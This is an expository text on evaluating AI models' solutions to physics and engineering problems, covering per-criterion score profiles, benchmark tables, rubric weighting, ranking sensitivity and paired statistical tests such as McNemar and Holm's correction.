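Once researchers have tested a grader, they can use its scores to describe the model that solved the problems. A profile, meaning one score for each criterion, can show where the answers fail and suggest a remedy. Take two invented models that each get 70 of 100 problems right:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer right | 70 | 70 |
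| Method sound | 95 | 72 |
| Arithmetic right | 74 | 97 |

Model X usually chooses the right method but makes arithmetic errors, so a calculator should help. Model Y calculates well but often chooses the wrong method, so a list of formulas would probably help it more than a calculator. Someone who saw only the final answers would have no reason to treat the two models differently.

The profile doesn't show how many correct final answers came from a sound method. Y used an unsound method in 28 answers, and anywhere from none to all 28 of them could have reached the correct result. To find out, a researcher has to count the answers that pass the final-answer criterion but fail the method criterion, like answer D in the resistor problem.

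### Three checks before reading a profile

The first thing to check is how many answers each score is based on. In *WIP* (2026), Chen, Eggl and colleagues gave six models 24 assignments from engineering coursework. All six scored 100% on programming, but only four of the assignments tested it. A model that can solve half of such tasks would still get all four right about one time in sixteen.

A reader also needs to know how the researcher scored steps that the grader couldn't see. Suppose that 60 of 100 answers show their calculations, 54 of those 60 contain no arithmetic error, and the other 40 give only results. The arithmetic score is 90% if the researcher leaves the 40 out, 94% if they count as passes and 54% if they count as failures. The clearest way to report this is "54 of 60, with 40 not observed".

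The test's settings can also cause missing answers. Apostolakis and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 at medium effort on their truss problems because, at high effort, the models sometimes used up the output limit before answering. A truncated answer fails on completeness, but raising the limit may fix this even if the model understands statics no better.

Finally, a criterion can't distinguish between models that all score close to the maximum. In the coursework study, all six models averaged above 96% on designing algorithms. Scores differed much only on the short conceptual questions, where they ranged from 86.94% to 96.67%.

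### The profiles in TPS-CalcBench

The heat-shield benchmark by Zheng and colleagues has unusually detailed profiles. These are the scores of three of its models on the 420 problems:

| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result within 1% | 51.9% | 33.6% | 9.8% |
| Result within 10% | 80.9% | 61.9% | 23.6% |
| Correct final unit | 87.6% | 72.1% | 52.6% |
| Formula selection (0–2) | 1.86 | 1.61 | 1.11 |
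| Parameter identification | 1.91 | 1.76 | 1.42 |
| Unit consistency | 1.89 | 1.70 | 1.37 |
| Calculation accuracy | 1.84 | 1.56 | 1.22 |
| Physical plausibility | 1.79 | 1.40 | 1.04 |
| Justification of assumptions | 1.63 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Interpretation of the result | 1.77 | 1.32 | 0.90 |
| Clarity of presentation | 1.91 | 1.73 | 1.36 |
| Total process score (0–100) | 87.85 | 71.75 | 42.00 |

All three models scored lowest on justifying their assumptions. Their results could still be right, because a model can make the right assumption without stating it. Gemini 3 Flash scored higher on reading the given values and presenting the solution than on choosing a formula. Zheng and colleagues say it can organise a calculation but often starts from the wrong equation.

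The scores also fall from left to right in every row. The better models may be better at everything, but the same pattern would appear if one overall impression influenced all eight of the judge's scores.

The researchers counted a problem without a usable answer as a unit error, so the score for units also depends on how many problems a model answered. GPT-5.2 gave usable answers to 95.0% of the problems, and about 92% of those answers had correct units. DeepSeek-V3.1 had correct units on only 81.7% of all problems but in about 93% of its usable answers, slightly more than GPT-5.2. Someone choosing a model for daily work needs the share of all problems, since a missing answer is no use. The share of usable answers is the better measure for studying how models handle units, although the unanswered problems may have been harder.

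A result within 1% can still have the wrong unit, so 51.9% is not the share of fully correct results. The two percentages for GPT-5.2 show only that it got both the number and the unit right on between 39.5% and 51.9% of the problems.

### Changing one thing and watching the other scores

A low score suggests a remedy, but the remedy still has to be tested. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 write out each numerical expression, then used a Python program to evaluate it. If arithmetic was the problem, calculation accuracy should rise. Formula selection should stay the same, because the program doesn't choose the equations.

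As expected, GPT-5.2's score for calculation accuracy rose, from 1.84 to 1.96, while its score for formula selection did not change. This is some evidence that the judge distinguished the two criteria. The total rose by 2.1 points, but with the researchers' weights, the better arithmetic accounts for only 0.9 of them. The rest must come from elsewhere, perhaps from plausibility, since a correct number is more likely to look reasonable.

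In other tests the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a page of 20 common formulas, a seven-step procedure to follow, or extra training on choosing formulas:

| Help for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Change in formula selection | Change in total |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator | none | +2.7 |
| Formula sheet | +0.12 | +5.0 |
| Seven-step procedure | +0.02 | +7.2 |
| Training on formulas | +0.26 | +9.7 |

The seven-step procedure raised the total score more than the formula sheet did. It told the model to justify its formula, check whether the result was plausible and explain what it meant, all of which the rubric rewards. The score for justifying assumptions rose from 0.92 to 1.61, and the scores for plausibility and interpretation also rose. The model wrote down more of what the judge was looking for, but its scores for formula selection and calculation accuracy barely changed. An engineer may still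 prefer these answers because stated assumptions are easier to check.

The calculator and formula-sheet tests may have been very small. The calculator raised the share of GPT-5.2's results within 1% from 52.4% to 57.1%. These percentages, like the other four in that comparison, correspond to whole numbers out of 42. If there were 42 problems, GPT-5.2 gained two results within 1% from the calculator and one from the formula sheet, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained two from the calculator and three from the formula sheet. The two remedies would then differ by one problem for each model. The researchers may instead have used all 420 problems and rounded their counts to the nearest ten.

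### The right conclusion from the wrong theory

One problem in the benchmark requires a proof instead of a number. The model has to show why the pressure, lift and wave-drag coefficients of a body stop depending on the Mach number M (the speed of the flow divided by the speed of sound) when M is very high. The standard proof uses the equations for oblique shock waves. For a surface at an angle θ to the flow, it gives a pressure coefficient of about 2 sin²θ, which doesn't contain M.

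GPT-5.2 started from linearised supersonic theory, a simplification that works up to about Mach 3 and breaks down at hypersonic speeds. It stretched one coordinate by a factor of √(M² − 1), which removes M from the equation for the flow, and concluded that the pressure coefficient doesn't depend on M. A grader who compared only the conclusions would have passed it.

The fault is that the Mach number is still there, hidden in the stretched coordinate, and putting in numbers exposes it. In linearised theory, the pressure coefficient is 2θ/√(M² − 1), with θ in radians. For a surface at 10 degrees, that gives 0.035 at Mach 10 and 0.017 at Mach 20, so the coefficient roughly halves when it should stay the same. The correct limit is about 0.060. Trying a second speed is the same kind of check as trying an 18 V source on answer D.

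The judge in Zheng and colleagues' study gave GPT-5.2's proof 0 for formula selection and a total of 20 out of 100. The wrong theory accounts for 20 of the lost points, so the judge took another 60 from the other seven criteria. Some of those deductions were fair, because the assumption was unjustified and the result was misinterpreted. But even if the proof deserved nothing for plausibility, assumptions and interpretation, the judge still deducted 35 of the 55 points for parameters, units, arithmetic and presentation. Anyone reading those four scores would look for faults that probably weren't there.

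To estimate how common such answers are, the researchers counted results within 10% whose process score was below 70. These made up 16% of GPT-5.2's results within 10% and 40% of Gemini 3 Flash's, and this is the share that matters to someone deciding whether to trust a number that looks right. They made up 12.6% of all GPT-5.2's scored answers and 9.5% of Gemini's, but Gemini's figure is lower because far fewer of its results were within 10%.

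The 70-point limit is a poor way to find flawed methods, though. A solution with full marks for formulas, parameters, units and arithmetic but none on the other criteria gets 65 points, so it counts as weak working. A solution that uses the wrong formula but gets full marks on the other seven criteria scores 80 and counts as strong. Counting the answers with a good result and a 0 for formula selection would work better.

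### Recomputing the totals

The published scores contain enough information for readers to check them. An output limit cut off many of the judge's reports, and for those Zheng and colleagues kept the total but had no scores for the separate criteria. GPT-5.2 has 240 complete reports and 160 with only a total, so its eight averages cover 57% of the problems. The table lists 95.4% coverage beside these averages, but that figure includes the reports with only a total.

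The total is a weighted average. Formula selection counts for 20%; parameters, units and calculation for 15% each; plausibility, interpretation and presentation for 10% each; and assumptions for 5%. With GPT-5.2's averages, this gives

100 × [0.20 × 1.86 + 0.15 × (1.91 + 1.89 + 1.84) + 0.10 × (1.79 + 1.77 + 1.91) + 0.05 × 1.63] / 2 = 92.3

The reported total is 87.85. The last column below shows what the answers without separate scores would have to average to explain the gap:

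| Model | Recomputed | Reported | Complete reports / total only | Average needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92.3 | 87.85 | 240 / 160 | 81 |
| GLM-5 | 89.0 | 79.82 | 240 / 180 | 68 |
| GPT-5.1 | 87.6 | 82.18 | 200 / 140 | 74 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 59.2 | 42.00 | 320 / 90 | −19 |

An average of 81 is quite possible. A judge writes more about an answer with many faults, so its reports on poor answers are more likely to reach the limit. If that is what happened, the separate averages come mostly from the better answers and overstate the models' performance. GLM-5 also ranks above GPT-5.1 on the separate averages but below it on the reported totals.

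Gemini 3 Flash's missing scores can't explain its gap. Even if all 90 unscored answers had received 0, its total would be about 46, not 42. The averages, the counts or the total must be wrong, but a reader can't tell which.

The paper shows other signs of carelessness. In a small pilot, the human scores for presentation average 2.22 on a scale that ends at 2. The paper evaluates 13 models, but ranks 12 of them and excludes 6. Its figures can illustrate how to read a profile, but they are too unreliable to support a choice between GPT-5.1 and GLM-5.

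### What error counts leave out

Some studies count types of error instead of scoring each criterion. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CMPhysBench*, tested 18 models on 520 problems about the physics of solids and related topics, most of them at graduate level. GPT-4o then sorted the wrong answers of 17 of the models into eight types. The table shows four of the types for four of the models:

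| Model | Concepts | Mathematics or logic | Units | Broken or incomplete output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 294 | 110 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 231 | 134 | 6 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking | 123 | 98 | 0 | 172 |
| o3 | 147 | 116 | 4 | 0 |

No model had more than 6 unit errors, while conceptual errors ranged from 123 to 325. The problems gave the models few chances to make unit errors, so the low counts don't show that language models rarely get units wrong. Some answers are numerical, but the prompt told the models to work with the symbols in the question and finish with a formula. A formula for a particle's lifetime in terms of its mass, for example, contains no unit prefix that a model could get wrong.

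The label counts probably leave out some unit errors too. GPT-4o could assign several labels to an answer, but it averaged roughly one per wrong answer. If an answer has both a wrong concept and a wrong unit, a single label will usually be for the concept error.

Even that label can be doubtful. In one published example, o3's answer for a particle's lifetime was four times too long because it left out a factor of 2 in the strength of the interaction. The factor is needed because the particle decays into two identical ones. Leaving it out looks like misapplying a rule of physics, but GPT-4o labelled it a mathematical or logical mistake.

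Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking had the fewest conceptual errors of all 17 models, largely because 172 of its outputs were broken or incomplete. Without the thinking mode, the same model had no such outputs and 231 conceptual errors. An output that breaks off gives the grader less to mark wrong, so a low error count is hard to interpret without the number of readable answers.

The table's rows for o3-mini and o4-mini are identical in seven of eight columns, which suggests a copying error.

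Units play no separate part in Loubet, Zittlau and colleagues (2025), in *Using large language models for solving thermodynamic problems*, but numerical errors do. Experts graded answers to 22 problems, each of which the models solved three times, and assigned every lost half-point to a type of error. On the 13 simple problems, the losses were as follows:

| Model | Wrong assumptions | Numerical errors | All half-points lost | Without numerical errors |
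|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 23 | 2 | 37 | 35 |
| GPT-4o | 21 | 8 | 40 | 32 |
| Llama 3.1 | 12 | 23 | 73 | 50 |
| le Chat | 15 | 47 | 88 | 41 |

GPT-4 and GPT-4o could run Python code and the other two models could not, which explains much of the difference. Without the numerical errors, le Chat would be close to the GPT models. The last column is only a calculation, but like a low arithmetic score, it suggests that a calculator would help. A calculator would not have helped much with the nine advanced problems, where GPT-4o lost one half-point to numerical errors and 71 to wrong assumptions.

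The counts measure lost points rather than separate mistakes. One simple problem describes a gas that exchanges no heat with its surroundings but doesn't state that the process is reversible. Every model in the main test assumed in all three attempts that it was. The problem is worth 4.5 points, so each model could have lost up to 27 half-points on it across the three attempts. This one misunderstanding may account for most of the 23 half-points that GPT-4 lost through wrong assumptions. These models are all from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the counts is not much of a guide to current ones.

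Counting errors can also lead to the wrong remedy. Xu and colleagues examined 100 wrong answers by Claude Opus 4.6 to Olympiad-level physics problems. They attributed 31% to misreading the physical situation, 25% to using the wrong law, 18% to algebra and 6% to numerical mistakes. If Opus fails on about 72% of the problems, fixing every numerical mistake would raise its answer score by only about 4 points.

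When Opus had access to Python on 400 of the problems, its answer score rose by 15.0 percentage points and its process score by 9.3. The subset had a larger share of numerical and equation answers, which must have helped. Python can also do algebra, and algebraic and numerical mistakes together could account for about 17 points. GPT-4o gained only 3.5 points, partly because it used Python on 44% of the problems, while Opus used it on 98%.

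The labels are also uncertain. The paper's example of an algebraic error is a solution that takes the radius of an electron's orbit as 18.0 m instead of 18.0 cm. This is a unit error like the one in answer C, and the paper's definitions would class it as a numerical mistake. With the larger radius, the electron would have about 1,800 times the energy of the light that released it, which is impossible. The model nevertheless reported an ordinary-looking 1.3 eV, which doesn't follow from its working, and a single label doesn't record this second error.

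### Answer scores and process scores

Error counts cover only wrong answers, whereas a process score also covers the working behind the right ones. On the Olympiad benchmark, Grok-4.2 led on final answers and Claude Opus 4.6 led on process. This difference does not necessarily mean that Grok-4.2 was lucky and Claude Opus 4.6 was careful.

A five-step solution that goes wrong only in the last step gets 80% for process and nothing for the final answer. A solver can therefore get a high process score from many solutions that begin well but reach wrong answers. Opus made its first error at step 2.48 on average, compared with step 1.57 for GPT-4o, and 46% of the steps Opus failed were partly right.

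Grok-4.2 solved 21.8% of the problems without an error in any step, about 30% more than Opus did. Since 33.7% of Grok's final answers were right, at least a third of those right answers came from solutions with a step that did not get full marks. Some of those steps may only have lacked an explanation, so the share of answers like D may be smaller. Grok's better answer score was not simply luck, since it also had more flawless solutions than Opus.

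The process score covers only the steps the model wrote. A model loses no process marks for skipping a difficult step, and it can get full marks if it stops after three correct steps. The process score is therefore best read alongside the completeness score.

Scoring each step is most useful when one of the scores helps explain a wrong result. In one problem, Opus had to find the thickness of a transparent film from a graph of how much light it let through. It derived the right formula but read the spacing between the peaks as 10 THz instead of about 2.35 THz, so it calculated a thickness of 11.5 µm instead of about 50 µm. The marks for the five steps were 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0.5. From these, a researcher can see that the model needs help with reading the graph rather than with optics.

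The last mark should arguably have been 1, because the calculation was correct given the misread value. In another published example, a step that carried forward a wrong coefficient got 0. So the benchmark's process scores also depend on how the judge treated errors that followed from earlier ones.

### Current models near the ceiling

Final answers now leave little room for telling the best models apart on many physics problems. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review apparent failures on six benchmarks. On the three benchmarks with problems from public sources, 148 of 152 failures came from the grader or from faulty questions and reference answers, and only 4 from the model. The researchers then corrected or removed the faulty questions and graded new answers in one consistent way. These are some of the results for GPT-5.6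 Sol:

| Benchmark | Before | After | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM-Physics | 13.0% | 94.6% | 100 → 74 |
| HLE-Physics | 47.3% | 78.7% | 202 → 116 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 61.0% | 87.2% | 50 → 49 |
| CritPt | 32.3% | 87.5% | 70 → 54 |

Sorting the original failures on PRISM-Physics by criterion would mostly have meant classifying the grader's mistakes. It therefore makes sense to have an expert read a sample of a strong model's failures before looking for weaknesses in the model.

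But the corrected scores are somewhat generous. On four of the benchmarks, including HLE-Physics, the physicists reviewed only questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed, so faulty questions that the model passed could remain. Removing 86 questions that the model never answered correctly would raise a score of 47.3% to 82%, so the rise on HLE-Physics could come entirely from the change of questions. The result for CMT-Benchmark is more convincing because the researchers kept 49 of the 50 questions and repaired 29 of them. All of these scores measure final answers, so they don't show whether the methods were sound.

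Ran and colleagues looked more closely at how strong models still fail. In their own benchmark, models must write and run a program for each of 436 atmospheric science problems, so arithmetic slips largely disappear. GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 97.6%, the equivalent of missing about ten problems. With so few failures, a difference between two strong models can easily be due to chance.

Most of the models' remaining failures are in method. Models sometimes name the right formula but don't apply it consistently through a long calculation, or they use a familiar method that the problem's conditions rule out, as GPT-5.2 did in its proof. To compare strong models on method, researchers need many more problems in which the most obvious formula gives the wrong answer.

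## Combining criteria and comparing models

A teacher who has to give one grade, or an engineer who has to choose one model, needs a way to turn five scores into one decision. The usual way is a weighted sum:

total = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + w₄s₄ + w₅s₅

Here s is the score on a criterion, from 0 (not met) to 1 (met), and w is that criterion's weight. The weights add up to 100.

The choice of weights can reverse the ranking of two answers. On the part B got wrong, its answer is complete and has a sound method and the right units, but the arithmetic and final answer are wrong. On the part D got wrong, only the method is wrong.

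| Criterion | Equal weights | B | D | Method-heavy weights | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Method | 20 | 20 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Final answer | 20 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Arithmetic | 20 | 0 | 20 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Units | 20 | 20 | 20 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| **Total** | 100 | **60** | **80** | 100 | **75** | **60** |

B scores higher overall whenever method has more weight than arithmetic and the final answer combined, because the two answers differ only on these three criteria.

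A tutor should prefer the second ranking, since D's false formula will fail on the next problem and B only needs to divide more carefully. Someone who only needs the power in this resistor is better served by D, and could put all the weight on the final answer, which gives D 100 and B 0. For a safety-critical calculation, neither ranking is useful, because B's result is wrong and D's formula fails at any other source voltage.

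### What a weighted sum assumes

A weighted sum lets strength on one criterion make up for failure on another. With equal weights, several minor criteria can outweigh an important one. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, give the example of a response that named the wrong capital of France but scored higher than a correct one because it had a heading and a friendly closing. As Dhole and colleagues point out, a weighted sum also assumes that each criterion contributes independently. It can't express a rule such as "the final answer counts only if the method is sound".

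The formula also assumes that each mistake loses points on only one criterion, but B's slip in division loses points on both arithmetic and the final answer. If a teacher drops the final answer criterion and gives the other four 25 points each, B and D both score 75. D's 20-point lead when all five criteria have equal weight therefore comes entirely from penalizing B's slip twice.

The total also depends on how missing evidence is treated. If a student writes only "16 mW", the answer earns all 45 points available for completeness, final answer and units under the method-heavy weighting. Its score is 100% if method and arithmetic are left out of the total and 45% if they count as zero. Rao and Callison-Burch let users of their grading framework choose either rule.

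### Minimums, caps and profiles

A required minimum on a criterion prevents an answer from making up for a serious failure with points earned elsewhere. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of software engineering tasks, uses two kinds of minimum. Gates are conditions that carry no weight, for example that the project's own tests still pass. Blockers are essential criteria that cap the total score, for example at 60%, if the solution fails them. If method were a blocker with a cap of 60, D would fall from 80 to 60 under equal weights and tie with B, so the cap should be chosen as carefully as the weights.

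For the safety-critical calculation, a sound method, a correct result and correct units should all be gates, and of the five answers only A would pass. But gates make the total depend heavily on the judge. If the judge wrongly fails a sound method, the answer loses 40 points under the method-heavy weights and all its points under a gate. A criterion should become a gate only if the judge rarely fails answers that meet it, or if a person reviews each failure.

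There is some evidence that such rules bring scores closer to the reference scores. *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (2026) describes rubrics in which doing well on other criteria can't make up for some failures. With the same judge, these rubrics gave the exact reference score more often than weighted sums did on all four datasets where the judge scored single responses.

A cap on deductions limits how many points an answer can lose for one fault. If the grader applies only the larger of the two deductions for B's slip, B scores 80 with equal weights, the same as D, and 85 with the method-heavy weights. Another kind of cap keeps the total from falling below zero when penalties exceed the points earned, as in Rao and Callison-Burch's framework. Once the total reaches zero, further faults don't lower it, so two answers can both score zero even if one is worse.

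The third alternative is to report the profile without a total. A reader can still rank some answers by the Pareto rule, under which one answer is better than another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. A beats B, C and D by this rule, but the rule can't rank those three against one another. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, argue that anyone who names a winner in such conflicts should declare the trade-off behind the choice.

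Rough agreement on the weights may be enough to choose between B and D. Suppose a department agrees that method should count for 30 to 50 points, arithmetic for 10 to 15 and the final answer for 5 to 10. B's lead over D is the method weight minus the other two, so it lies between 5 and 35 points, and B wins under every weighting the department would accept. When Pan, Xia and colleagues added partial trade-offs of this kind to a set of human ratings, the share of comparisons they could decide rose by 2.5 percentage points over the Pareto rule alone. However, 3.9% of the newly decided comparisons disagreed with the raters' overall preferences, against 0.9% of those the Pareto rule decided.

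Asking a language model for the overall verdict is a poor substitute for declared weights. The same researchers gave six open-weight models the exact criterion scores of two responses and told them to apply the Pareto rule, leave conflicts undecided and not count how many criteria each response won. The models still named a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 conflicts, depending on the model. In 577 cases, a model chose the same response after the researchers swapped the order, and that response was always the one ahead on more criteria, as D is when compared with B.

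Models with reasoning switched on broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgments. But when GPT-6.1-sol was given the responses themselves and no rule for trade-offs, its output did not state the trade-off in 29.8% of 400 conflicts.

### Where the weights come from

Published rubrics differ a good deal. *Interpretability Framework for LLMs in Undergraduate Calculus* (Dakshit and Sinha Roy, 2025) describes one that mathematics faculty used to mark a language model's answers to university exams. It gives 30% for the method, 40% for carrying it out, and 10% each for the final answer, for notation and units, and for clarity. The table compares this rubric with the process score of the heat-shield benchmark, TPS-CalcBench. In each row, B and D get nothing on the criteria they fail and full marks on the rest, except where the calculus rubric's other rules apply.

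| Rubric | Method | Arithmetic | Units | Final answer | Other | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat-shield benchmark | 20 | 15 | 15 | scored separately | 50 | 85 | 80 |
| Calculus, weights alone | 30 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 70 |
| Calculus, with its other rules | 30 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 80–90 | at most 30 |

The last two rows come from the same rubric. A program that used only its published percentages would rank D above B, the reverse of the order a marker would reach by following the whole rubric. The text accompanying the percentages says that a minor arithmetic error with a correct method usually leaves 80% to 90% of the points, while an incorrect method earns no more than 25% to 30%. A correct final answer earns nothing if the work is largely wrong.

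Zheng and colleagues justify their weights by the consequences of each failure. Formula selection has the highest weight because a wrong equation "is not patchable", and justification of assumptions has the lowest because it affects trust in the result more than its correctness. This reasoning supports the order of the weights but not their size, since it would fit a weight of 40 for the formula as well as it fits 20. At 20, choosing the right formula counts for no more than interpretation and presentation together.

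Experts can also agree on weights, or a researcher can infer them from past grading. Rao and Callison-Burch had no published weights for the chemistry exams they studied, so they fitted weights to the totals that teaching assistants had given. On three of the four questions, the fitted weights explained at least 98.5% of the variation in the totals. Such weights describe how a department grades, which may differ from how it would choose to grade on reflection.

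Yang and colleagues have a language model compare the criteria in pairs and judge which is more important. The more important criterion of a pair should get a fixed multiple of the other's weight, and an eigenvector calculation finds the weights that fit all the comparisons best. Suppose the model judges method more important than each of the other four criteria and considers those four equal:

| Chosen multiple | Weight of method | Weight of each other criterion | B | D |
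|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 27.3 | 18.2 | 63.6 | 72.7 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| 3 | 42.9 | 14.3 | 71.4 | 57.1 |

The comparisons are the same in all three rows, so the choice between B and D depends on the multiple the researcher picks. Yang and colleagues report that their weights predicted people's preferences better than equal weights on six benchmarks. *From Structure to Validity* (2026), however, kept the criteria and the judgments fixed, varied how they were combined, and found no consistent improvement, so better weights probably can't make up for poor criteria.

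### Testing a ranking against other weights

Because no argument fixes the weights exactly, a researcher should check whether the ranking depends on them. This needs no new judging if the criterion scores are available:

1. Recompute the totals with equal weights and with a few other defensible sets.
2. Vary one important weight from zero upwards and share out the rest in the original proportions.
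3. Report which models change places, and at what weight.

The third step can be done exactly because the total changes linearly with the weight. If the other four criteria share the remaining weight equally, B's total overtakes D's when the weight on method reaches 33.3 points.

*ReFigBench* (2026) shows why it is useful to vary the weights. The benchmark scores language models on redrawing scientific figures as editable slides, with 25 of 100 points for editability. For the model MiniMax-M3, a specialised workflow and a simpler one had almost identical totals, but only near the weight that the researchers had chosen. The totals are equal at an editability weight of 25.3, and the specialised workflow is ahead at lower weights and behind at higher ones. For GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex software, the specialised workflow stayed ahead up to a weight of 45.8, so that result depends much less on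 the choice of weight.

Some rankings barely change when the criteria are weighted differently. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests nine models on investment banking tasks, experienced bankers agreed on a weight of 1, 3, 5 or 10 for each criterion. Replacing these with equal weights, or with 1, 9, 25 and 100, never moved a model by more than one place. Tripling the weight of one category at a time swapped only the models in third and fourth place, which had scored 53.6% and 53.2%.

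Other rankings are more sensitive to how the components are combined. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) varied the component weights and the scale of one component in the scoring of an industrial AI competition. Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if they are reversed, averaged 0.61 between the new rankings and the official one. With 11 teams, that means about 11 of the 55 pairs of teams changed order on average. One component was on a different scale from the others, which in effect changed its weight, so all scores should be on a common scale before they are added.

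A ranking that stays the same when the weights change doesn't prove that the weights are right. If models that score higher on one criterion also tend to score higher on the others, almost any weights will produce the same ranking, even if the scores are correlated because the judge applied one overall impression to all five criteria.

### Comparing two models on the same problems

Suppose models X and Y each answer the same 200 problems, and a program checks the units:

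| | Y right | Y wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **X right** | 150 | 18 |
| **X wrong** | 6 | 26 |

X has correct units in 84% of its answers and Y in 78%. To judge whether this lead of 6 percentage points could be chance, a researcher should compare the models problem by problem. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains why this gives a more precise result:

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y)

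The covariance is positive if both models tend to score lower on the same problems, and subtracting it removes the part of the uncertainty that comes from the choice of problems. Treating the two sets of answers as unrelated gives a 95% confidence interval of about −1.7 to 13.7 points for X's lead, and pairing the answers by problem narrows the interval to about 1.3 to 10.7 points.

For yes-or-no scores, the exact McNemar test uses only the 24 problems on which the models differ. If they were equally good, each of these problems would be as likely to go to X as to Y, like 24 tosses of a coin. With b problems for one model and c for the other, the p-value is

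p = 2 × Σ C(b + c, i) / 2^(b + c), for i from 0 to the smaller of b and c

C(24, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the 24 problems. For a split of 18 to 6, the sum gives p ≈ 0.023. A split at least this uneven would occur in about 2.3% of such tests between equally good models.

The McNemar test doesn't work for weighted totals or partial credit, where the difference on a problem can take many values. The researcher can instead use a bootstrap, drawing 200 problems at random from the 200, with repeats allowed, and recomputing the difference between the models. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the confidence interval. Each draw must include both models' answers to a problem and their scores on all five criteria. Similarly, Rao and Callison-Burch decided against a McNemar test on single verdicts in their chemistry study because several verdicts concerned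 the same student's response.

Problems that share a circuit or a template should be drawn together as a group. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a study of research proposals by language models, drawing whole groups of related comparisons widened the confidence intervals by 11% to 27%.

According to *Lost in the Request* (2026), the bootstrap is overconfident when the models differ on only a few items, whereas the exact McNemar test remains valid. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) also warns, based on simulations, against using bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items.

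Arawjo warns more strongly about scores from a model judge. If the judge is more lenient with X's style than with Y's, a test on the raw scores can show a clear difference where none exists, even when the judge agrees closely with people overall. To correct for this, have people mark some of the problems, then estimate the judge's error from those and subtract it. Suppose the judge puts X ahead by 6 points on method, but on the problems that experts also marked, it gives X a lead 5 points larger than the experts do. The corrected lead is 1 point, and its confidence interval must include the uncertainty from the smaller sample that the experts marked.

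### Correcting for five criteria

A researcher who tests all five criteria has five chances of a false alarm. If the models were equally good and the tests independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. Holm's method keeps this chance at 5% or less. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with stricter limits at the start:

| Position | Smallest | Second | Third | Fourth | Largest |
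|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 0.05 / 5 = 0.01 | 0.05 / 4 = 0.0125 | 0.05 / 3 = 0.0167 | 0.05 / 2 = 0.025 | 0.05 |

The researcher stops at the first p-value above its limit and claims no difference for that criterion or any after it. If the p-value for units, 0.023, is the smallest of the five, it is above its limit of 0.01, so the researcher can't claim a difference on any criterion. With a split of 19 to 5 instead of 18 to 6, p would be 0.0066, and X's lead on units would be significant. A result that depends on one problem needs a larger test before anyone draws a conclusion either way.

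The correction depends on which tests are grouped together. If units had been the only question from the start, a p-value of 0.023 would have been low enough. Restricting the analysis to units is legitimate before the results are known but misleading afterwards, so *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) fixes the groups of tests before looking at any p-value. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), a study of whether models give in to users, tried three groupings, and the choice of grouping determined whether one of its findings passed.

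Stricter limits also require more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a given difference at the 0.01 limit, a researcher needs about 1.5 times as many problems as at 0.05.

### Why five criteria are not five pieces of evidence

Suppose model Y's output stops early on 10 problems that model X completes, and the models do equally well on every other problem. If the grader fails the incomplete answers on all five criteria, X leads by 10 to 0 on each criterion. Each p-value is 0.002, and all five results remain significant after Holm's correction. The report would list five significant advantages for X, although Y may only have needed a higher output limit.

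Holm's method is still valid here, because it controls false alarms even when the tests are correlated. But counting the five results as separate confirmations is a mistake. If method, arithmetic and units were marked "not observed" on the broken answers, X would be ahead only on completeness and the final answer.

Scores on different criteria can also be correlated because one fault causes another, as when B's slip makes the result wrong, or because the grader's overall impression affects every score. Human graders are also influenced by their overall impressions. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, the more affected of two human raters showed at least as much of this effect as any model judge on both sets of essays. Replacing the model judge with a person therefore doesn't guarantee independent scores.

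*Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) found correlations of at least 0.45 between every pair of its five criteria and concluded that they probably measure two or three underlying qualities. Correlated criteria can provide less information than the same number of independent ones. If every pair of five criteria has a correlation of r, and their scores have equal variance, their average is as precise as the average of 5 / (1 + 4r) independent scores, or about 1.7 when r = 0.5.

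If two criteria measure nearly the same thing, that thing counts twice in the total, even if the weights look balanced. *BenchScope* (2026) describes this problem in a ranking of 4,576 models that averages several tests, two of which provide almost the same information. Moderate random changes to the weights changed which model ranked first 19% of the time.

A researcher should list the problems behind each lead before reporting that one model is better on several criteria. A lead of 12 problems on units and another of 12 on the final answer may come from 24 different problems or from the same 12.
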